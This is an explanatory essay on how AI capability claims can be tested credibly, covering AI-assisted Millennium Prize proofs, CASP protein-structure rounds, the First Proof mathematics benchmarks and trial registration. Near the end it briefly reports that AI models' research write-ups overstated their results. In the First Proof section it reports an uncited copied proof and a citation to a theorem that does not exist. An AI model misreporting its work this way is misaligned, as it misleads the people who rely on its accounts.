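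The institute has not ruled on AI authorship. Its rules allow it to give a prize to "one person" or to divide it among several solvers "or their heirs", which suggests that the drafters had humans in mind. The rules do not cover a proof that a person found with a company's model. In its December update, the institute concedes that it devised the rules when computers were far less capable, but maintains that the principles behind them remain valid. The update names Alpöge as the person who announced the proof and does not mention Claude or Anthropic.

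### Attempts, cost and human help

A fixed list limits how many failed problems a developer can hide. Six Millennium Problems were open at the start of September 2026, so a company that announced one solution could have failed on at most five others. A weak system with a 2% chance on each problem would solve at least one of the six only 11% of the time, while a strong system with a 50% chance on each would do so 98% of the time. A success from this list raises the odds that the system is strong rather than weak by a factor of about 8.6. If the company could pick its success from a hundred problems, the factor would be only 1.15.

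Those percentages are chances per problem, regardless of how many times the developer tries it, and a prize list does not limit attempts. In at least one earlier failed attempt, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and the model instead produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The public heard of this failure because it produced something publishable. An attempt that produced nothing would probably have stayed private.

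The rules also don't require solvers to report the resources they used. OpenAI volunteered a token count for Navier–Stokes but not a dollar cost. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports an outside guess that the computing cost the company nearly $1 million, about the value of the prize. The agents took 88 hours, but that figure leaves out years of human preparation. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the AI used. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year extending it with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and they posted related results for two other systems of fluid equations the day before OpenAI's announcement.

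The Riemann proof was also a collaboration. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge wrote of having discovered the proof "working with Claude". *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The institute can divide a prize between people, but it has no procedure for determining how much of a proof the model could have found without expert guidance, so finding out what Claude can do alone requires a different test.

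### Long silence, then a sudden signal

A list of a few very hard problems provides almost no information about a system that is not yet good enough to solve them. Suppose one system has a 0.01% chance of solving each of six problems and another has a 1% chance. The second still fails on all six 94% of the time, so a score of zero raises the odds that a system is the weaker one by a factor of only 1.06. If the system solves a problem named beforehand, the odds that it is the stronger one rise by a factor of 100.

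Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven problems on the Clay list, in 2002 and 2003, and the other six stood for more than two decades. At the end of August 2026, AI systems had solved none of them, even though they had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May and the Jacobian conjecture in July. By November 20, less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, AI had helped to settle two of the six and half of a third. Someone who followed only the Clay list would have seen no progress and then a sudden leap. Much of that leap was due to the list's lack of easier problems that improving systems could have solved earlier.

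The list still can't supply a useful success rate. The first solutions to the two solved problems came from different companies' models, so two out of six is not the success rate of either model.

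## Blind prediction in protein structure: how CASP works

The Clay list gave almost no sign of AI's progress until systems could solve its problems outright. Researchers can track progress more closely with regular rounds of many problems that vary in difficulty and have unpublished answers. Entrants attempt the same problems by the same deadline, and independent assessors score the results. The model case is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which biologists have held every two years since 1994.

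A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends heavily on that shape. Laboratories can easily read the sequence of amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. Biologists have therefore tried since the 1970s to compute the shape from the sequence.

In the early 1990s it was hard to tell how well methods for predicting protein structure worked. A group could test its program on proteins whose shapes were already public, adjust the program until its output matched, and publish the best examples. Even careful researchers could let their knowledge of the answer influence the method. According to Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, co-founded CASP to measure whether some methods really worked better than others. The organisers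 recall in their overview of the 2024 round (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*) that the early assessments tested whether the methods were of any use at all.

### From sequence to score

A round begins with laboratories offering protein structures as "targets" for prediction. For CASP17, the 2026 round, they had until July 10 to offer any structure they expected to finish by the end of the summer. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* told them to keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference material and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, until the predictions were in. In return, they could co-author papers in a special journal issue. Most of these laboratories would have done the experiments anyway, so CASP gets the structures at little cost.

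The organisers released the targets' amino-acid sequences from late April to the end of July. Groups usually have three weeks to return a prediction, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The organisers planned a shorter window for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, because laboratories can now obtain some RNA structures quickly. Servers, which are automatic programs, typically have only three days. Expert groups can add human judgement, but CASP also ranks the servers separately, so readers can see how well a method works without human help. Readers could not do this with the 2026 proofs of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

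Each group may submit up to five predictions for a target, and it labels one as its first choice before anyone knows which is best. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026), a mid-season count, lists 25,945 submissions, including 5,668 first choices.

Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. They see a number in place of each group's name, so the test is blind on both sides. Under the rules on the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) page, assessors can't compete in the part of the experiment they judge, and entrants must not contact them directly. The assessors may add new measures, so some criteria may not be settled until late. The risk of bias is small because the assessors have no entry to favour and apply the previous round's criteria where they can.

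Finally, the organisers publish all the predictions and their scores. A group can skip a difficult target, but it can't enter a bad prediction and then keep it private.

### A worked example of GDT_TS

CASP's main score for single protein chains is the GDT_TS, short for global distance test total score. A program lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid lies from its true position. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, the score is the average of four percentages: the shares of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.

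Suppose a chain has ten amino acids and the prediction misplaces them by 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.5, 1.8, 3, 5 and 20 ångströms.

| Cutoff | Atoms within the cutoff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 2 Å | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 4 Å | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 8 Å | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The GDT_TS is (40 + 70 + 80 + 90) ÷ 4 = 70. An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, is the square root of the average squared error, which here is 6.7 ångströms. If the last atom were 40 ångströms out, the deviation would nearly double to 12.8, but the GDT_TS would still be 70. So one loose end of a chain can't ruin the GDT_TS of an otherwise good prediction.

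A score in the 20s means the prediction looks nothing like the real protein, and 100 is a perfect match. Scores in between reflect partial success, so a method that improves from 30 to 45 has made visible progress even if it has not yet predicted any protein accurately.

### Slow years, then AlphaFold

Accuracy rose slowly between the mid-1990s and 2016, mostly on moderately hard proteins, while the hardest remained intractable, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. Chen puts scores before 2020 generally in the 30s to 50s. The failures were useful because everyone could see them. Moult told Chen that researchers would have spent years on some fashionable ideas if CASP had not clearly shown that they were "duds".

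DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018, and its program AlphaFold came top (*DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, Scientific American). The organisers describe that round as the first in which methods correctly computed the overall folds of most proteins.

In 2020, at CASP14, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median GDT_TS of 92.4. The median shows how often the program did well, because it means that AlphaFold 2 scored at least 92.4 on half of the targets. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, an account by one of the laboratories that supplied a target, places that score in the range of experimental structures. Even on the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, which means it got most of the details right, while the next-best predictions scored below 60 and got only the general arrangement of the chain right.

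### Why outsiders believed the 2020 result

Biologists would have had good reason to doubt the same figure if DeepMind had measured it on proteins of its own choosing. The company could have picked proteins that suited its program, or the program could have been trained on their structures. Outsiders couldn't try the program because DeepMind did not publish the full method until 2021.

At CASP, the laboratories and organisers chose the proteins, and researchers had used the accuracy score, GDT_TS, for about two decades. Dozens of rival groups worked on the same sequences. If the 2020 targets had been unusually easy, those groups would have scored well too, so easy targets could not explain the size of AlphaFold 2's lead.

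That left the possibility of cheating, which the assessors took seriously. At an online meeting in August 2020, they knew the leading entrant only as group 427. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". A structure might have leaked from a laboratory, for example.

Andrei Lupas, another assessor, could check with a protein his own laboratory had failed to solve. The laboratory, at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, had X-ray data from a membrane protein of an archaeon, a single-celled organism. X-ray data lack some of the information needed to reconstruct a shape, but a sufficiently accurate model can supply it. The organisers added the protein to the round as target T1100. Nobody knew its structure, so AlphaFold 2 couldn't have obtained it from a leak. AlphaFold 2's prediction scored about 80, against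 about 55 for the next-best groups, and the laboratory used it to solve the structure.

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its new system, IsoDDE, was more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar combinations of molecules. The blogger amorehead, in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, called the results impressive but objected that outsiders could not verify them without access to the model. Outsiders had no access to AlphaFold 2 either when it won CASP in 2020, but CASP could still test it because entrants have to submit only their predictions and a description of their method.

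### CASP16 and CASP17

In CASP16, held in 2024, 110 research groups used 200 methods to submit more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that accuracy on single protein chains hardly changed from 2022, probably because the best predictions already agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. In three cases, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest improvements to the experimental structure. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* calls predicting the fold of a single protein domain, a compact unit within a chain, "nearly solved".

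Other results were much weaker:

- **Protein complexes.** Many proteins work only when joined to others. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of these targets to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult.
- **RNA.** Deep learning, the kind of AI behind AlphaFold, did no better than older methods. Both did very badly when no similar structure was available to copy from.
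- **Drug-like molecules.** AlphaFold 3 placed about half of them accurately enough to satisfy a demanding chemist. Entrants predicted how strongly the molecules bind much less successfully, even after the organisers gave them the experimental structures.
- **Moving proteins.** Some proteins switch between shapes. Of ten targets with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of those had an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

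A CASP figure may describe one method or the best prediction from any group. For almost every drug-like molecule, at least one group submitted an accurate prediction, but most individual methods failed on many of those molecules. Choosing the best entry for each molecule afterwards makes the field look better than any single method a biologist could use.

The ranking of groups can also depend on which of their five predictions counts. The teams MULTICOM and Kiharalab led on complexes when the assessors took each group's best prediction. Their advantage shrank when only first choices counted, because they were not especially good at identifying their own best predictions. A biologist studying a new protein has no known structure to check predictions against, so the first-choice score is a better guide to practical use.

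The prediction season for CASP17 had ended by September 11, 2026, and the conference opened in Rome on November 30. The organisers focused this round on areas where deep learning still fails, including RNA and immune complexes. They also first released targets without the number of copies of each chain in a complex, then released them again with it. Rounds before 2024 had always supplied this number, although a working biologist may not know it.

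The first news of the results was *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on information from one of the winners, the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. It credits a joint team from the centre and Nankai University with several first places, including the overall score for single chains. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their answers. The first places come from different kinds of ranking; on complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA, for instance, the team was first only among servers. CASP has so many categories that several teams can truthfully announce that they won something, but anyone can check the published scores for the rankings that a team leaves out.

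### Targets, entry and money

CASP gets its targets from laboratories that choose what to study for their own reasons, such as medical importance or the chance of getting a usable crystal, so the targets are not a random sample of all proteins. Some countries also have many more of these laboratories than others. According to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, American groups supplied 46 of the 103 structures proposed for CASP16, and British groups supplied 16. A method's score on these targets may not reflect its accuracy on proteins that laboratories rarely attempt.

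The organisers then filter for difficulty. In 2026 they advised laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 models well is probably too easy to be worth submitting. This filtering keeps the test useful as methods improve, but a fall in the average score between rounds may only mean that the targets became harder. It also means that CASP scores will usually underestimate how well a method would do on an ordinary protein.

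Entry is voluntary, so a company can stay away if it expects to do badly, and the best system may not take part. The organisers can partly make up for this when a system is public. In CASP16 they used AlphaFold 3 as a comparison on drug-like molecules, and it beat every participating group. They could not have done the same with a private system like IsoDDE.

DeepMind also chose which scientific problem to work on. Moult told Scientific American in August 2026 (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*) that the company had picked protein structure because it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. CASP's rules prevent an entrant from choosing easy proteins, but they can't show whether DeepMind would do equally well in a field with messier evidence. Even within biology, Moult's 2020 verdict that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction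 applied to single chains, and CASP16 showed how much that left out.

CASP depends on public money as well as on donated structures. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024), a grant record of the US National Institutes of Health, lists an award of $638,990 for 2024 and a project period that ended on May 31, 2025, between two rounds. CASP continued on its usual two-year schedule, with registration for CASP17 opening on March 31, 2026, and the organisers' website still credits an NIH institute as sponsor. Its survival was not guaranteed, since D3R, a similar series of tests for drug-like molecules, is no longer active. A break would have been damaging, because the 2020 result was convincing in large part due to the 26 years of comparable tests behind it.

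### Which AI capabilities could have a CASP

CASP worked because it had a steady supply of new experimental structures and a measure that the field accepted. Laboratories supplied 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, about 80 per round, and predictions were judged by how close the predicted chain was to the experimental one.

CASP's newer categories show what happens when either condition is missing. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, which limits both the data for training AI systems and the choice of targets. For one flexible protein in CASP16, the organisers had two kinds of experimental data, and the predictions that best fitted one kind did not rank highly on the other. For drug-like molecules, specialists count a prediction as a success if it is within 2.5 ångströms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think 1 ångström is closer to what a chemist needs,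 so an entrant could look successful by the first standard but mediocre by the second.

Some other parts of biology have similar programmes. Bigler, a science writer for the NIH institute that funds CASP, names two, CAPRI for interactions between proteins and CAFA for protein function. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, in which entrants predict how silencing a gene affects a cell. The institute silenced 300 genes in human embryonic cells, released the data on 150 for training, used 50 for a public leaderboard and held back 100 for the final ranking. It can produce new answers whenever it can pay for more experiments. The measure is less secure than CASP's, because scientists still disagree about whether a virtual cell is workable.

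Organisers can also pay for laboratory tests to get answers in protein design, where an AI system invents a new protein and there is no existing structure to predict. *“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动* (江, 2026) reports that the organisers of a Chinese contest launched in September 2026 promise to test at least 5,000 designs in the laboratory, free to entrants. The organisers will screen the designs before testing them, so if the screening works at all, the success rate among the tested designs would be higher than the rate among all the designs.

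General-purpose AI agents could enter tests like these too. Zheng (2026, *Dream-Folding-Bench*) found that coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately when they couldn't. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. A search might turn up the answer for a protein whose structure is already public, but for a CASP target it could find only related structures, which every entrant may use.

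Some software tasks could meet both conditions. Programmers repair new faults every day, and a project's own tests can often show whether a repair works. Forecasting also meets them, since events keep supplying new answers. An agreed measure is much harder to find for good advice, original writing or safe behaviour in unfamiliar situations, however many new examples the organisers collect.

The main difficulty in mathematics is finding enough finished, unpublished proofs. Experts or a proof checker can usually tell whether a proof is correct, but no institution collects hundreds of unpublished ones on a fixed schedule the way CASP collects protein structures. First Proof's organisers had to find theirs in mathematicians' current research.

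## Unpublished research problems as a test for AI: First Proof

First Proof began as a test of whether AI systems can solve problems from mathematicians' own research without expert guidance. Its eleven founders include Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Lauren Williams of Harvard and Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014. When they published their first questions in February 2026, most mathematical tests of AI used contest problems, which Abouzaid and colleagues considered an artificial domain. Research-level tests had other limits. For example, nearly all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and their answers were numbers or formulas that a computer could check, so it did not test whether a system could write a proof.

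The founders of First Proof chose questions that had come up in a mathematician's own work, that the mathematician had already solved, and whose solutions had never appeared online or in a talk. If they had used published theorems, a correct proof might have come from a paper the model found rather than from reasoning, because the leading models search papers well and readily restate a question in different terms. The chosen questions also suit a test better than open problems do, because the founders know that each has an answer of manageable length. The test does not cover whether AI can find good questions or invent new concepts, which the founders believe make up most of the important work in modern mathematics.

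### February: ten questions and no enforced rules

The founders tested models from Google and OpenAI on about 20 questions, partly to find the limit of what the models could solve, and kept ten. They wanted questions for which the models found no earlier answer. Each question had to fit on a page and have a proof of about five pages or less, because public systems could not yet handle much more. Most of the ten were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a main theorem.

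On February 5 the founders published the questions and an encrypted copy of the answers, which they unlocked at the end of February 13. In between, anyone could try any system as many times as they liked. The founders ruled out human mathematical help and asked entrants to share complete transcripts, but they enforced neither and did not grade the submissions. Mathematicians discussed the submissions on a public message board. Abouzaid and colleagues warned that the exercise was not yet a benchmark.

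The founders had also run their own tests, giving public models one attempt per question. The models produced a confident proof every time, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Experts had picked the ten questions for their secrecy, but a nearly identical proof of question 9 turned out to exist already, which made that success doubtful. An archived copy of Hairer's website also held a sketch of the answer to question 1, though the models still failed to complete it.

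### The attempts by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model that it was still training. The model solved questions 9 and 10 early on and others as its training progressed, so the results came from several versions. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising. After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand parts of some proofs, and for some questions they chose the best of several attempts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the ten proofs were probably correct. After reading the official commentary, OpenAI withdrew its claim about question 2, leaving at least five. OpenAI conceded that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

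Google gave the questions to Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs, checks them and revises them. No person intervened while it worked. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that it solved six of the ten. They ran two versions of the agent on different underlying models, and for each question they used their own expertise to designate the preferred answer. Because they published both sets of answers, readers can see how much that choice was worth:

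| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Serious flaw | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| Total | 4 | 5 |

Neither version solved six on its own. Feng and colleagues did not think the rules forbade people from selecting the best answer, but they noted that doing so offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with the AI's ability.

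Both versions declined to answer the other four questions. This made their output more useful to a mathematician checking it, since nine of the twelve proofs they produced were acceptable. On question 8, the seven experts largely agreed about the mathematics but differed on whether a sketchy proof counted as publishable after minor revisions, which shows why a test needs a grading scheme.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a survey from November 2026, still puts the two companies' scores at about five and six out of ten. These scores can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's staff helped their model in ways that Google's did not, and neither score comes from a single attempt. The two sets of solutions had only three problems in common, so together the companies had plausible proofs for eight of the ten.

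### June: the organisers run the tests themselves

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the founders found some of the February proofs almost impossible to check and often couldn't tell how much mathematicians had helped. For the second batch, they set up a nonprofit foundation, ran every system themselves and paid for expert grading.

The organisers asked mathematicians in many fields for problems whose proofs were unpublished, ran to at most eight pages and needed a nonstandard insight. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies from March to September, and not to show the problems to any AI system unless the provider kept no data. In late April the contributors tested the candidate problems on several public models without data retention, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The tests couldn't include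 ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because OpenAI did not offer it without data retention. The organisers dropped two candidate problems whose answers followed too easily from published work.

To enter, a team had to submit code that called only publicly available models, and let the organisers publish the code, the answers and the logs. This excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Williams argued that a public service should test systems that the public can use. The drawback is that the results give little information about the leading companies' private systems. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, said it would have been good to see where the real frontier was (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). OpenAI was the only large company to take part. Three university teams entered harnesses.

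The organisers ran the four systems on their own cloud account between May 28 and June 1. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return one answer to each, with no human interaction. The organisers did not cap tokens, so a system could write and discard dozens of drafts without any person choosing among them.

Thirty referees then graded the answers, with two or three reading each one. They saw animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection, and the first two grades counted as a pass. A correct proof passed no matter how badly it was written or referenced. A mathematical gap counted as a minor revision if the referee decided that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction.

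The verdicts and costs in *First Proof Second Batch* give these totals:

| System | Team | Passes out of 10 | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

These costs include the failures, unlike the prices OpenAI gave for its ten August results. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 cost $951, and the referees rejected its answer. The UCLA harness, which used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, produced passing answers to the same five problems as that model did by itself, at about 41 times the cost. Momus's low score may partly reflect technical faults, since its team reported signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four calls to the model.

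On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. As with the best predictions in CASP, that figure combines several entrants' successes and is not any one system's score.

### Whether the best system scored six or seven

The editors settled on a single verdict for every answer, and ProofCouncil had exactly six passes. Castelvecchi also reports six, but Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports "six or seven" and attributes the uncertainty to borderline answers.

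The possible seventh is problem 6, for which ProofCouncil returned no answer after repeated errors on OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main underlying model, gave an essentially flawless proof for that problem. ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on the other nine, so the organisers thought it plausible that it would have passed problem 6 too. In October, First Proof (2026) described ProofCouncil's new score of nine as two more than in the previous batch, so the organisers appear to have later counted problem 6 as a pass.

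ProofCouncil's correct score in the test is six, because the referees had no seventh proof to read, though seven is a reasonable estimate of its score without the server errors. The lower score is a little unfair to ProofCouncil, since the organisers obtained ChatGPT's answer to the same problem on a separate retry. A rule made in advance about server failures would have treated both systems alike.

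### Difficulty statements written before the test

Each contributor also preregistered a statement of what was new in the proof, its strategy and the problem's estimated difficulty. The difficulty estimates were poor predictors of which problems AI would solve. Problem 7 had taken its contributors a few hours, and all four systems solved it. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, yet ChatGPT solved it for $11. Problem 4 had probably taken Larry Guth of MIT two weeks at one-third time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Williams suggested that the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas they needed.

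The statement for problem 2 shows how preregistration can prevent a success from looking more impressive than it is. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. That question had been open for almost 50 years, and problem 2 was a variant of it. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could probably solve the variant fairly quickly, while one who didn't might need years. He added that a correct solution unlike the published proof would leave him "wildly impressed".

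Three systems passed problem 2, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. A company that had run such a test privately could truthfully have announced that its AI had solved a variant of a famous 50-year-old problem. Because the earlier statement is public here, anyone can see that the systems did the easier of the two things Schwartz described.

They also failed to give Schwartz proper credit. ProofCouncil's answer followed the published paper line by line in places and reused its labels, but never cited it. Referees said that a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this. In problem 4, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake and credited one of Guth's earlier papers with a theorem that isn't in it. That theorem would have settled the question immediately.

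The best answer of the batch was ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, on random fluctuations in a heat equation. Three referees rated it essentially flawless. It used a different approach from the human proof, which had taken four to five weeks of work, and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. This is only one success, but the organisers' logs rule out the human help that made the February proofs hard to interpret.

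### October: a penalty for wrong answers

For the third batch, the organisers raised the limit on the human proofs to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system again had one attempt per problem, and about 30 referees again graded the answers blind. This time they scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. They could also give negative scores, to encourage systems to return nothing instead of a wrong proof.

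*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness was scored from −1 to 1, and that an answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a harness. MerLean, another team's harness, solved four. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Humanize, which used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, solved none.

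If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, a system should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five. The headline counts include only correct answers, so Siege got no credit for declining. A system that had submitted five wrong proofs instead would also have scored three out of ten, but would have wasted far more of the referees' time.

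First Proof reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 (about $210 per problem solved) and GPT-6 Astra cost $36 (about $5 per problem solved). Humanize cost about $2,000. Referees found Humanize generally less capable than the best model of December 2025, and First Proof concluded that open-weight systems lag much further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks. The evidence for this broader conclusion is thinner because it comes from one open model in one harness.

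The AI systems had become better at crediting earlier work but still did so unreliably. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition, so even the best system often produced correct proofs that were unpleasant to read.

It is harder to say how much AI improved between June and October. OpenAI's entry rose from five to seven, but the October problems were new and the rules allowed longer proofs. ProofCouncil had also changed its underlying models. The organisers could have separated the effect of better models from that of easier problems by also running the June version of ChatGPT on the October problems.

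Publishing the problems lets other teams try them, but without the same controls. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom worked on UCLA's June entry, later reported that a new harness had passed on all ten June problems and solved nine of the October ones. A language model, not a panel of referees, accepted those proofs. The team also lifted the time limit on two October problems after the harness had failed on them, and it then solved one. Jiang and colleagues say their results are not comparable with the official ones.

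Their own experiments show that such checking can be lenient. When the AI agents reviewed their own work, they rejected 3 of 831 intermediate claims. A separate AI checker rejected 20 of the 206 accepted claims it examined.

### What ten problems can support

A score of nine out of ten does not mean that a system would solve 90% of similar problems. Suppose the ten problems were a random sample from a large collection. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of success rates that fit the score reasonably well. If p is the share of problems solved, n is the number of problems, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

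(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For ProofCouncil, with p = 0.9 and n = 10, this gives (1.092 ± 0.267) ÷ 1.384, or about 60% to 98%. For GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten, the interval is 40% to 89%. Both intervals include 75%, so the two systems could be equally good. Humanize's score of zero is compatible with a success rate of up to 28%.

Since both systems attempted the same problems, a paired comparison is fairer than comparing the intervals. Both systems solved six of the problems, so those six can't help to separate them. Of the other four, ProofCouncil alone solved three and GPT-6 Astra alone solved one. If the systems were equally good, each of these four would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as three to one would be 10/16, or 62.5%. The difference is therefore not statistically significant under this test, called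 the sign test, which by convention requires a probability below 5%.

If a system solved every problem its rival solved, it would also have to solve at least six that the rival missed to reach that threshold, because a split of five to nil would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. If the rival alone solved one problem, the system would need at least eight that it alone solved. Even ProofCouncil's lead over MerLean, nine against four, falls short. Its lead over Humanize is clear, because a split of nine to nil would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

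Adding the June results still doesn't show a clear difference between ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model. In June, ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT did not, and ChatGPT passed one that ProofCouncil did not, the problem with the server errors. Combined with October, the split is five to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time if the two systems were equally good. First Proof says that extra computing can "significantly improve" on a single query to GPT-6 Astra. That is plausible, since ProofCouncil can call the same model many times and check its answers, but the counts alone don't establish it.

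A larger batch would make the two systems easier to compare. Suppose 30% of the problems are solved by ProofCouncil but not GPT-6 Astra, and 10% by GPT-6 Astra but not ProofCouncil. A test would then need roughly 75 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. First Proof would struggle to find and review that many. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and in June 30 referees took two days to review 39 answers.

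These calculations account only for chance variation from random sampling, and First Proof does not choose its problems at random. Mathematicians volunteer them, and the organisers balance the fields and remove problems that are too easy to find in the literature. A longer list chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but would not make the problems more typical of mathematical research.

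### Unseen results in AI research

Researchers can run the same kind of test in other fields if they have a finished result that the models have not seen. Epoch AI tried this with machine learning in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they did not know about. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Like CASP's scores, these percentages measure partial success.

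The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they could invent such a method. First Proof avoids this exposure by using new problems for every batch.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This is a useful warning against treating working code as finished research. It is a very weak estimate of the agents' success rate, since the 95% Wilson interval for zero successes in two attempts is 0% to 66%.

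## Registering every attempt, as clinical trials do

First Proof's organisers know how many problems each system failed because they run the systems themselves. They can't count the failures in tests that AI companies run privately on their own models. Medicine has a similar problem because drug companies test their own drugs. Its main remedy is a public register, where researchers enter each trial before it begins so that anyone can later see which trials have no published results.

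A register of AI tests would work the same way. A developer would list the test problems before running its system, and every problem on the list would count towards the score.

### What a registration contains and who requires it

The largest register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and holds more than half a million entries. An entry must give the study's purpose, design and locations, who may take part, whether it is still recruiting, and its outcomes, according to *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). An outcome is something the researchers measure, such as deaths or scores on a depression scale. The researchers name at least one primary outcome, by which they will judge the treatment, and list the others as secondary.

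Naming the primary outcome matters because a trial can measure many things. If a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one. The register dates each entry and keeps earlier versions, so a reader can see whether the researchers changed the primary outcome after the trial began.

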